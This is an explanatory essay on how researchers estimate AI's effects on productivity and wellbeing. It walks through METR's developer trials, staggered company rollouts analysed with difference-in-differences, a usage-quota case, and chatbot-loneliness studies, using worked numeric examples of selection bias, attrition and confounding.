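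Some developers submitted tasks but didn't finish them when they had to work without AI. One finished none of their no-AI tasks. This attrition can make the two groups of finished tasks differ, even though tasks were assigned at random. Suppose that developers forecast two hours for every task, but one in five turns out to need ten hours without AI, and AI cuts every task's time by 20%. If developers abandon the ten-hour tasks when they can't use AI, the finished tasks average 2 hours without AI and 2.88 hours with it. AI will seem to make tasks take 44% longer. A regression on the logarithm of time is less sensitive to long tasks, but would still show a 10% increase. Controlling for the forecasts doesn't help, because nobody foresaw which tasks would be long.

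Finally, time became hard to measure when developers ran several agents at once. Suppose a developer has two tasks that would each take an hour by hand. She gives them to two agents at the same time, and both are done an hour later. If she reports an hour for each task, the trial finds no saving, although she finished in half the time. If she reports only the minutes she spent typing, she may leave out the effort of switching between tasks and make AI look better than it was.

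### How withheld tasks change the estimate

Suppose AI would save 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks, 30% on a quarter and 80% on the remaining quarter. If all the tasks would take equally long by hand, the average saving is

0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 + 0.25 × 80 = 32.5%.

If the developer withholds the last group, the trial measures

(0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 30) ÷ 0.75 = 16.7%.

The trial's estimate is correct for the tasks it includes, but it is about half the true figure for the developer's work as a whole. A regression on the logarithm of time would show a larger drop, from about 42% to 17%, because logarithms give more weight to very large proportional savings.

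The real trial probably lost a smaller share of its tasks, since METR's 30 to 50% is the share of developers who withheld at least some tasks. If 40% of developers each withheld a quarter of their tasks, a tenth of all tasks would be missing. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) calculates an overall time saving of 6% from METR's data. If AI would have saved 80% on the missing tenth, the full figure would be 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 80 = 13.4%. It would reach 30% only if about a third of all tasks were missing. These calculations exclude the developers who refused to join.

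### Is the result a lower bound?

METR argues that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true effect, because the missing developers and tasks are the ones where AI would save the most time. In the example, this holds as long as AI would have saved more than 16.7% of the time on the withheld tasks. But developers decide which tasks to withhold based on how much time they expect AI to save, and in the first trial AI slowed them down when they had expected it to save time.

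If AI would have saved only 10% on the withheld quarter of tasks, the true average would be 15%, and the trial's estimate of 17% would be slightly too high. If AI would have slowed those tasks down by 20%, the true average would be 7.5%, and the trial's estimate would be more than twice that.

METR's argument holds even if developers are generally overconfident, though. If they overestimate the saving by 40 points on every task, the tasks they withhold are still the ones where AI helps most. The argument fails only if they can't tell which tasks AI will speed up more than others.

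TFD's analysis offers weak evidence that they can. AI saved 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This difference fits METR's argument, but TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it made the difference larger, and gave no confidence intervals. The cutoff also separates long tasks from short ones, since AI can't save an hour on a 40-minute task.

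TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer with a hierarchical model. The average saving was 7%, and the largest for any developer was 25%. Each developer had only about 14 tasks, so the model shrinks these estimates heavily toward the average, and the real differences between developers may be larger.

To see what selection might have hidden, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing developers gained as much as the best one in the trial. This gave a time saving of about 20%. TFD presents this as a rough exercise, not a correction, because the data contain nothing about the people who stayed away. The true saving could be above 20%, because tasks like the one that takes two hours instead of 20 may hardly appear in the data.

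Other biases could make the measured time saving too high. Developers who have grown used to AI may be slower without it than they were before they had it. The trial would then overstate how much faster they are than they used to be, but it would still correctly measure how much slower they'd be without AI today. Some developers also told METR that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. The measured saving would be too small if they wrote extra tests when using AI, and too large if they wrote careless code.

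People also change what they work on. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who writes documents, which take an hour each, and pull requests, which take five hours each by hand and one hour with AI. Before AI, the engineer produces four documents and 0.8 of a pull request in an eight-hour day. With AI, the engineer produces four of each.

- The old day's work now takes 4.8 hours, so the engineer is 1.67 times as fast.
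- The new day's work would have taken 24 hours by hand, so by that measure the engineer is 3 times as fast.
- The value of the day's work rises by a factor in between, which is 2.24 under METR's assumptions.

METR thinks the tasks in its trials were somewhere between the mix developers used to work on and the mix they work on now. An estimate from the trials can therefore understate the time saved on developers' current work and still overstate the gain in value.

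METR is probably right that developers in late 2025 saved more time than the trial measured, since most of the known problems lower the estimate. But "bound" is too strong, because the argument depends on forecasts that were badly wrong in the first trial. The argument also doesn't show how much more time developers saved.

### Six replacements for the trial

METR listed six ways to continue. They measure different things, and only the first three compare people who have AI with people who don't.

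| Design | What it would measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | The assistance effect on work developers choose | Some will still refuse or withhold tasks |
| Fixed tasks, with or without AI | The assistance effect on those tasks | The tasks may be unlike people's own work |
| AI for all of a developer's tasks or for none | The assistance effect on a whole workload, including parallel agents | More refusals, less precision |
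| Observational data, such as transcripts | What people do with AI | Nobody works without it |
| Questionnaires | What people believe AI does for them | Beliefs can be far off |
| Tests of agents alone | The model's performance alone | No person takes part |

Randomising whole developers would stop them from choosing tasks with the random assignment in mind, but it would bring back the differences in skill that the original design removed. If developers' typical speeds differ by about 50% and METR divides 57 of them into two groups, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 13%, even with unlimited tasks per person. The trial could easily miss a time saving of 10 or 20%. Half the participants would also have to give up AI completely, which even fewer people would accept.

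If researchers assign fixed tasks, developers can't withhold tasks of their own, but they can still refuse to join. Nobody can do the same task for the first time twice, so this design also has to compare different people.

METR could also change the odds, an option that isn't on its list. A developer who won't accept an even chance of doing a 20-hour task by hand might accept a 10% chance. The analyst would then give each of these tasks done without AI a weight of ten, as with the router's recorded probabilities. With 100 of these tasks, only about ten would be done by hand, so the estimate would be noisy, but it would include tasks that are now missing. METR could also ask developers to list the tasks they refuse to submit at any odds, which would at least show how many there are.

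### What METR has published since

A week before it announced the redesign, METR (2026) published a trial run of the observational approach, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, and METR divided that by the time each person spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound, partly because people use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have done. Of eight pull requests that one staff member checked, the equivalent of three and a half were work of this kind. The staff member with the highest ratio also ran the most agents at once, which suggests that a trial of one task at a time may miss part of the benefit.

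The transcripts contain only work that people chose to do with AI, whereas the trial contains only work that people were willing to do without it. The true effect doesn't necessarily lie between the two results, because the people, tools and tasks were all different.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. Their median estimate was that AI made them 3 times as fast, while the median estimate of the increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial, where developers overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points. The survey is also subject to selection, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

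In July, METR (2026) examined how much more research value someone creates by producing eight times as much code. This depends on how important code is compared with the rest of a researcher's work. In the simplest standard economic model, if code accounts for a third of the value and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code only doubles the total value.

METR also spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times. It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. METR had no version of Anthropic without AI to compare with, so the 80% rests on judgments about what else could have caused the change. METR disclosed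 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

METR's newest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, gave every participant AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and all had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

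Nobody has to work without AI in this design, nobody can withhold a task, and counting only active human time reduces the problem of waiting for agents. But the 1.8 is only a model effect for a single task. A series of such pilots could link each new model to the one before, much as workers who change jobs link employers. To estimate the assistance effect, at least one link would have to compare working with a model to working without AI. The early-2025 trial is such a link, but it used different people and tasks, and multiplying its result by later speed-ups would assume that these differences don't matter.

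Another approach is to find people who don't have AI yet. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run studies of how AI affects human performance. One of the solutions they collected is a phased rollout, in which everyone gets access but some get it later. The comparison group only has to wait for a tool, which is easier to accept than giving up one they already use. However, the number of software developers who don't have AI yet is shrinking.

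## Company rollouts: comparing workers before and after they adopt AI

Some companies have introduced AI assistants in stages, so researchers can use the staff who are still waiting as a comparison group. But companies rarely choose the order by lottery, so the staff who go first may differ from the rest. Economists therefore compare the change in each group's performance rather than its level.

### Difference-in-differences in four numbers

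Suppose one support team gets an assistant in June and another doesn't. The table shows how many customer problems the average worker solves per day.

| Team | May | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the assistant in June | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| Has no assistant | 30 | 33 | +3 |

In July the team with the assistant solves 7 fewer problems a day than the other team, so comparing the two teams in that month alone makes the assistant look harmful. If we instead compare the team only with its own past, we attribute all 6 extra problems to the assistant, even though the other team also improved by 3, perhaps because customers ask easier questions in summer. Difference-in-differences subtracts the other team's improvement from that of the team with the assistant, which gives an assistance effect of 6 − 3 = 3 problems a day.

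This is correct only if the first team would also have improved by 3 without the assistant. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. It allows the teams to start at different levels. If the first team consists of new hires who would have improved by 5 anyway, the true effect is only 1.

"The same change" can also mean either the same number of problems or the same percentage. The second team improved by 3 problems, which is 10%. If the first team would also have improved by 10% without AI, it would have reached 22, and the effect is 4 problems instead of 3.

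Nobody can observe what the first team would have done without the assistant, but an analyst can look at earlier months. If that team was already catching up in the spring, the assumption is doubtful. If the gap between the two teams held steady until June, the assumption is more believable, but something else may have changed in June, such as the first team's manager.

With many workers and many starting dates, analysts usually fit a regression:

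output = worker effect + month effect + assistance effect × (1 if the worker has the assistant that month, 0 if not) + noise

The worker effect removes lasting differences in skill, and the month effect removes changes that affect everyone equally. Neither removes other changes that affect only the people who got the assistant.

### Customer-support workers

The best-known study of this kind is *Generative AI at Work* by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. An early version covered 5,179 customer-support workers, according to the literature review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). Their company rolled out an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and workers could use or ignore them.

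Workers got the assistant at different times, so the researchers compared those who had it with those who didn't have it yet, with a fixed effect for each worker. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that access raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 14%, and the study's published version gives 15%. The outcome came from the company's own records, so the result doesn't depend on an AI judge.

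In the early version, novices and low-skilled workers solved 34% more problems per hour, while the most skilled and experienced workers gained very little. A company with mostly veteran staff should therefore expect a gain of much less than 14%.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond suggest that the assistant passed skill from strong workers to weak ones. It was trained on past conversations, including those of the company's best workers, so novices could see roughly what an expert would have written. Experts gained little because they already knew what to write. If this is right, some of the measured effect of the assistant comes from the experts whose conversations made its suggestions useful.

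A larger gain for novices doesn't prove this, since any tool that supplies decent answers will help most where people's own answers are worst. Outages provide better evidence. When the assistant was unavailable, workers who had been using it still did better than they had before they got it, which suggests they had learned something and weren't just copying its answers.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a newer experiment, found a similar pattern within single conversations. It studied customer-service staff at the Chinese company Alibaba, whose assistant mainly helped them identify a problem and propose a solution. Staff also worked faster later in the chat, when the assistant was no longer active. This is weak evidence of lasting skill, because they may have benefited from a well-organised start.

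The assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied used a GPT model from before ChatGPT. That model is now several generations old, so the 14% gain is weak evidence of what a current assistant would add. Skill transfer may also matter less now, because a current model contains far more knowledge than training on the work of one company's best staff could add.

### When early users become the comparison group

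A staggered rollout can give misleading estimates if the regression compares people who get the assistant later with people who already have it. Suppose an early team solves 2 more problems a day than before in its first month with the assistant, and 4 more than before from its second month on. A late team gets the assistant one month after the early team and immediately solves 2 more a day. The early team's output also rises by 2 that month, so comparing the two teams' changes gives an effect of zero, even though the assistant helped both.

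Newer methods avoid this by comparing each group only with people who don't have the assistant yet or never get it. But the rollout can affect those people too. If they learn tricks from colleagues who have the assistant, the measured effect will be too small. If they have to check those colleagues' extra work, their own output may fall, which would make the measured effect too large.

### Choosing people by how much they later use AI

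Many employees get access to an assistant but hardly use it, so researchers often study only those who use it regularly. In *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace*, Counts (2026) analysed Microsoft 365 records from several large international companies. Among people who used the AI more than 100 times in the 20 weeks after adopting it, productivity actions, such as creating content in Word, rose by 21.2%, and communication actions rose by 7.1%.

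Both figures come from difference-in-differences, but selecting people by their later use can bring selection bias back. Suppose 1,000 people who each perform 100 actions a week adopt an assistant that has no effect on their activity. Afterwards, half happen to get busier and perform 120 actions a week, while the other half perform 80. Busier people have more occasions to use the assistant, so 60% of them use it more than 100 times, compared with 20% of the others.

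That leaves 300 busy people and 100 quiet ones among the heavy users. Their average is

(300 × 120 + 100 × 80) ÷ 400 = 110 actions a week.

Heavy users seem to gain 10% from an assistant that has no effect. Worker fixed effects don't correct this, because everyone started at 100, and checking earlier months would reveal no problem. The parallel trends assumption held for all 1,000 adopters together, whose average stayed at 100. It failed only when the analyst singled out the heavy users.

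Counts also found that among people who had used the AI 100 to 500 times, activity kept rising with use. This could mean that more use brings more benefit, but the pattern would look the same if busier people just used everything more. However, reading and organising email decreased, which is hard to explain if people were just busier, so the AI probably caused at least part of the change in how they worked.

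Selection can also enter through the comparison group. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) studied Microsoft engineers who used Claude Code or a similar agent, GitHub Copilot CLI, in one week of January 2026. The researchers predicted how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the agents, based on engineers who never used either, and treated the difference from the actual number as the effect. The effect lasted beyond the first few weeks. Because adopters were chosen from a single week, their later workload couldn't affect who counted as an adopter. But an engineer who got busy in March and tried an agent then would drop out of the comparison group, which could make that group look less productive than it should.

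### Giving out access at random

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, avoided these problems by randomising access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into the same suite. The experiment ran between September 2023 and October 2024, when each company could buy at most 300 licences. Sixty-six large firms recruited 7,137 workers and gave about half of them, chosen by lottery, a licence for six months. Microsoft's telemetry recorded what the workers did before and after, but not the content of their work.

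Over 90% of the workers who were assigned a licence used Copilot at least once, but the average worker used it in only 41% of weeks. Use varied widely between employers, from 6.3% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. The employer explained 25.6% of the variation in use, compared with 11.8% for workers' earlier habits in email, meetings and documents. In a log that mixes companies, heavy users will therefore come disproportionately from certain employers, which may also train or manage their staff differently.

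The study estimates two effects for each outcome. The first is the effect of access, which it estimates by comparing everyone assigned a licence, whether or not they used it, with everyone else. The second is the effect of regular use on people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they got a licence.

| Weekly outcome | Average before | Effect of access | Effect of regular use |
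|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on email | 11.65 | −1.29 | −3.56 |
| Hours in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.18 | +1.44 | +3.96 |
| Hours in Teams meetings | 5.22 | +0.08 (not significant) | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Documents completed | 0.76 | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |

Workers replied to about as many email threads as before, so they seem to have done the same email work in less time. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change on their own how they handle email, whereas shortening meetings requires colleagues to agree. Most participants had few colleagues with Copilot.

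To get from the first estimate to the second, the researchers used instrumental variables, as in the teacher lottery. They divided the effect of access by how much access raised the share of regular users. The two email figures imply that it raised this share by about 36 percentage points:

1.29 ÷ 0.36 = about 3.6 hours.

The division assumes that the licence saved no time for people who used Copilot in fewer than half of the weeks, which is unlikely to be exactly true. If the other 64% each saved half an hour, they would account for 0.32 of the 1.29 hours, and the saving for regular users would be 0.97 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.7 hours instead of 3.6.

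A company deciding whether to buy licences for similar staff should use the 1.3-hour figure, because some people who get a licence won't use it much. The larger figure is more relevant to someone who expects to use Copilot most weeks, although people who readily adopt a tool may also benefit from it more than others would. Both figures are for an early version of Copilot, and workers without a licence could use ChatGPT.

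The experiment doesn't contradict the 21.2% that Counts reports, because its estimate of the effect of regular use on completed documents has a 95% range of about −4% to +21%, and completing documents isn't the same as taking actions in Word. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on the experiment, describes a modest increase in the number of documents people created. But neither study measured the value of the work, and someone who saves an hour on email may not use it for anything more useful.

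### Anthropic's own employees

Anthropic has published a similar before-and-after comparison for much newer tools. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's October report, the company compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who didn't, using fixed effects for each person and each month. An engineer counted as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. Adopters added much more code after that month than before it.

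The person effects are important because the company's hiring changed, and the share of junior staff in technical departments fell from 21% to 14% between early 2025 and mid-2026. If senior engineers produce more than junior ones, average output would have risen even if nobody worked any faster. Commits per engineer were 5.1 times their December 2025 level, but some of that increase could come from the smaller share of junior staff.

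But engineers chose when to adopt, as the report acknowledges. Someone who starts a large coding project will write more code that month and probably open more agent sessions, so the project may cause both the adoption and the extra code. The 74 non-adopters may also be unusual. At a company where most engineers use agents, someone who never reached five sessions in a month might have a job that involves little coding.

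More code could also mean worse code. To check, Anthropic compared agent-written and handwritten code that the same person had added to the same folder in the same month. It found no difference in how much of the code people later deleted or reversed. The comparison is careful, but engineers may give agents the simpler parts. It also tracked deletions for only 90 days, and some faults take longer to appear.

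Wilmers and colleagues report that the gains extended beyond programmers, with Anthropic closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. But Anthropic's headcount tripled in a year while its revenue surged, and a sales team at a company with such fast-growing demand would probably have closed more deals anyway.

The employees' jobs changed at the same time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes several of the changes:

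- The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.
- The share of Claude sessions spent on managing agents, rather than on the work itself, rose from 10% to 22%.
- Employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025.
- Staff moved on to harder problems as soon as a new model arrived.

Month effects remove the influence of these changes only where they affected adopters and non-adopters equally. A new model, for example, mostly helps people who already use agents. The estimate therefore combines the effects of starting to use agents, of the agents getting better, and of whatever else employees reorganised around them. This combined effect may be more useful to a company that wants to know what happens when it adopts AI throughout, but it is a poor estimate of what the same engineer would gain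 on the same task.

### What happens when employers reward usage

These studies all use usage records to determine who adopted AI and how much they used it. Such records are less reliable when employees know their use is being counted. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a Chinese medical-device company that opened an internal assistant to about 5,000 employees in March 2025. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month, with a fine of about 2% of monthly pay for people who repeatedly fell short.

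By the end of June, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once, so the requirement got people to try it. But many were filling a quota. Among employees who used it in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Queries were concentrated in the last days of the month, and 31% of all queries were exact repeats or unrelated to work.

The true share of pointless queries may be higher, because a repeated question wasn't counted if someone changed even one word. The repeats clustered near the deadline, which suggests that most were not honest attempts to get a better answer, though some may have been. An AI classifier labeled whether each query was about work, and its labels agreed well with those of human readers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, where 1 is perfect agreement). The classifier wasn't given the date or the target that applied, so neither could influence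 its labels.

In July, headquarters halved the target to 100 but announced this in a memo that some branches treated as optional. Nineteen branches switched at once, others followed later, and 15 still enforced the old target in December. Gong and colleagues used this confusion for a difference-in-differences comparison of employees under the two targets:

| Outcome, per employee and month | Change after the target fell |
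|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 (about 30%) |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 |
| Other work queries | −2.7 (not significant) |
| Sales, for sales staff | +7% |

About 90% of the queries that disappeared were repeats or off-task. The estimated change in real work queries is less precise than "unchanged" suggests. Its 95% range runs from a fall of about 12 a month to a rise of about 6.

A branch that acts on a memo quickly may be better managed, but this would bias the results only if its queries or sales were also following a different trend. Gong and colleagues found no sign of that in earlier months, and the branches' characteristics didn't predict when they switched. The sales result is less certain, with a range of roughly 1 to 13%, and comes from only eight branches. It suggests that filling a quota wasted time that sales staff could have spent selling, but it doesn't show that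 using AI for real work lowers sales.

Usage dashboards would not detect the problem. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) describes Microsoft's Copilot analytics, which classify someone as a habitual user if they used Copilot in at least nine of the past twelve weeks, and as a power user if they also average at least 15 actions a week. An employee who typed nonsense every week to reach 200 queries a month would average about 46 a week, roughly three times the threshold for a power user.

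Counting hours has similar problems. Anthropic reported that its agents worked six times as many hours as its employees in August. The figure adds up the hours of agents working in parallel and assumes a 40-hour week for each employee. Ten agents that each spend an hour on the same bug count as ten hours of work, even if nine of them fail.

### Logs and surveys disagree about what people use AI for

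Researchers need to know which tasks people use AI for. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of American workers. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks of their occupation, from a standard government list, and asked which ones they did regularly and which they used AI for. They then compared the answers with published classifications of Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot conversations.

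No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4, even when both were chat logs. The ten most common tasks made up 46 to 61% of AI use in the chat logs but 22% in the survey.

Bick and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how classifiers label conversations. The task list combines an activity with its purpose, but a classifier usually has only the text and no information about the user's job. A lawyer who asks for clearer wording in a contract is drafting a legal document, but the request may look like simple editing. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were labeled "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers have an occupation that includes this task.

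The sources also differ because chat logs count uses and surveys count users. Suppose ten accountants each use AI once a month and one programmer uses it 200 times. Programming would make up 95% of the use in a chat log, but ten of the eleven users in a survey would be accountants. Both are correct, but an economist who wants to know how many workers AI might affect needs the survey. Some of the differences between the chat logs may also be real, because the three products attract different users.

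The survey has its own weaknesses, since people may forget what they used AI for, and each person could choose from only ten tasks. But the labelling problem also makes task fixed effects less reliable, because a category like "editing" may contain both a lawyer's contract and a student's essay.

Better task labels wouldn't remove the selection problem either. Bick and colleagues found that in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of the workers used AI, so people with very similar jobs make different choices about whether to use it. An analyst who compares adopters with non-adopters in the same job still has to explain why only some of them adopted AI.

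## Loneliness and wellbeing: does the assistant cause the harm?

People also choose how much to use an assistant in their private lives, and the choice may depend on how they feel. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* reports that people who relied on chatbots for companionship on Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, had lower wellbeing. The correlation was strongest, at −0.47, among those who gave companionship as their main reason for using the service. (Zero would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one.) That correlation is strong for wellbeing research, but it doesn't show that the chatbots caused harm.

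### Three explanations for one correlation

The assistant may make people lonelier, for example by taking up time they would have spent with friends. Lonely people may instead use it more because they have fewer people to talk to (reverse causation). Or something else, such as a breakup, may cause both the loneliness and the heavier use.

| Explanation | What happens over time | Effect of stopping |
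|---|---|---|
| The assistant causes loneliness | Use rises first, then loneliness | Loneliness falls |
| Lonely people use it more | Loneliness rises first, then use | None |
| A third event causes both | Both rise after the event and fade as the person recovers | None |

The order of events is useful evidence, but it can mislead. After a breakup, someone might start talking to a chatbot the same night but grow lonelier over several months as shared friends drift away. In a survey repeated every three months, their chatbot use would rise before their loneliness did, even though the chatbot had no effect.

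*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes research that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots later, and people who sought it tended to become lonelier. Both effects could be real and reinforce each other, but an event the survey didn't cover could still explain part of either pattern.

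### What OpenAI and MIT found in 2025

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined usage records with an experiment. OpenAI automatically analyzed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and surveyed some of the users. According to *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, one part of this work covered about 3 million voice conversations by 6,000 heavy users and used AI classifiers to search for signs of emotional involvement, such as pet names.

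Most people used ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, but a small group of heavy users often had emotional cues in their conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that very heavy use, such as that of the top tenth of users, was associated with more signs of emotional dependence and less socialising. Any of the three explanations could produce this result.

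In a four-week experiment, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with it. The participants sent over 300,000 messages, about 11 per person per day. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

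News coverage focused on a different result. Fortune (2025) wrote that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier", because participants who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers had not assigned the amount of use. If one participant chatted for an hour a day because she had nobody else to talk to, and another for five minutes because he was out with friends, the difference in their loneliness came from their social lives. Randomisation protects against reverse causation only for the variable the researchers randomised, and a correlation with any other variable is as open to it as one in a usage log.

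The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't measure the effect of having one.

Adjusting for the amount of use can also bias comparisons between versions of a chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* reports that people assigned to voice had better emotional wellbeing once the analysis controlled for how long they used it. Suppose half of the participants score 60 on a loneliness scale, the other half score 40, and no version of the chatbot changes anybody's score. With text, only the lonelier half talk for a long time. With voice, everyone does. Among people who talk for a long time, the average is 60 with text and 50 with voice, so voice looks 10 points better although it had no effect. To measure the effect of duration, researchers would have to assign it, perhaps with random daily limits.

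### How people used Claude, and how much

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2 December 2026) matched usage records with survey answers. The company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September. The users rated their life satisfaction, their capability, how well they knew their own minds, and their relationships.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* that the number of active minutes, active days and conversations on Claude.ai had almost no correlation with any of the four scores. Even the heaviest users did not score noticeably lower, though there were few of them. A stronger predictor was what Anthropic calls intentionality, meaning whether people felt they used AI deliberately and could control how much they used it.

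| Wellbeing score | Correlation with intentionality | Share of variation the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 0.36 | 13% |
| Relationships | 0.29 | 8% |
| Capability | 0.21 | 4% |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | 3% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. Even for self-knowledge, 87% of the variation between people has no linear relationship with how deliberately they use AI.

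These correlations may partly reflect some people's tendency to rate themselves highly on everything. When Anthropic adjusted for this, the correlations with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear, but the other two weakened, according to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese account of the report. Self-knowledge and intentionality also overlap in meaning. People who say they rely on their own judgment will probably also say they use AI deliberately.

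Anthropic wrote its own questionnaire, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026) gives its internal consistency as 0.60 to 0.69. Roughly a third or more of the variation in such scores is noise, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. If both scales had a reliability of 0.65, a measured correlation of 0.36 would imply a true one of 0.36 ÷ 0.65 = 0.55. The noise therefore biases the figures in the opposite direction from the habit of giving high marks.

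Noise is unlikely to explain why the study found no link with amount of use. With about 2,000 people, chance rarely produces a correlation larger than 0.04, so the study should have detected even a weak linear relationship. Heavy use could still be harmful, because people with good jobs may both use Claude more and feel better about their lives, which could hide the harm. Claude's records also don't include any time the same people spend on ChatGPT.

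Europa Press' *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the study can't show whether AI use affects wellbeing, wellbeing affects AI use, or something else affects both. Anthropic suggests, for example, that people who feel cut off from others may turn to AI when they could have asked a friend, which would be reverse causation.

The follow-up has the same weakness. The capability score fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, and by 0.27 points among people aged 18 to 24, while the other three scores did not change significantly. Only 28% of the original group answered again, and the study had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude. September is also when many young people start a course or a new job, which could make anyone feel less capable for a while. Changes in how much people used Claude did not explain the fall.

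### Taking the assistant away for two weeks

Stopping people from using AI tests the first explanation directly. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked the websites of 36 assistants.

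Loneliness fell by 0.10 more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). Two weeks after people were free to use AI again, the difference was 0.16 (p = 0.02).

The units are standard deviations of loneliness at the start of the study. A fall of 0.10 would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th, and a fall of 0.16 to about the 44th. Both effects are small. The p-values imply 95% ranges of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 for the first and 0.03 to 0.30 for the second. The benefit may not have grown after the two weeks ended.

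The first estimate may also be too high. Zhao and colleagues planned the sample to detect an effect of 0.3, so a much smaller effect would be significant only with some luck. With this much noise, an estimate has to reach about 0.09 to be significant. If the true effect were 0.05, any significant estimate in that direction would be at least almost twice the true effect.

**Attrition.** In the fourteen-day group, 14% of people didn't finish the final survey of the two weeks, compared with 26% of the one-day group. The likely reason is money, because people earned $80 for giving up AI for fourteen days and $5.71 for one day. The larger payment probably kept some people in the study who would otherwise have left, about 13.5% of those who finished in the fourteen-day group. To produce the whole effect of 0.10 standard deviations, their loneliness would have had to fall about 0.7 standard deviations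 (0.10 ÷ 0.135) more than everyone else's for reasons unrelated to AI. That seems unlikely, although a smaller difference could explain part of the result. Zhao and colleagues got a similar estimate when they gave more weight to people who resembled the dropouts.

Among those who finished, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the one-day group stayed off AI for the whole assigned period. The estimate of 0.10 compares people by assigned group, whether or not they complied. Dividing it by the fourteen-day group's compliance rate, the same correction used for Copilot licences, would raise it to about 0.10 ÷ 0.81 = 0.12. The researchers could detect ChatGPT messages sent from any device, but they relied on self-reports for other assistants used on a phone.

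Participants knew they were giving up AI, and some may have expected to feel less lonely or guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Zhao and colleagues made the comparison group abstain for a day so that both groups would feel they were in the same kind of experiment. This helps, but someone who gives up AI for fourteen days will probably expect a larger effect than someone who gives it up for one.

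Mood and general wellbeing did not improve significantly, which is some evidence against the idea that people just gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. However, someone who expects to see more of their friends might report less loneliness without reporting a better mood. Two weeks later, the fourteen-day group also reported using AI much less than the other group, but the usage records of those who shared them showed no significant difference. The records were too noisy to disprove the reports, but they don't confirm them.

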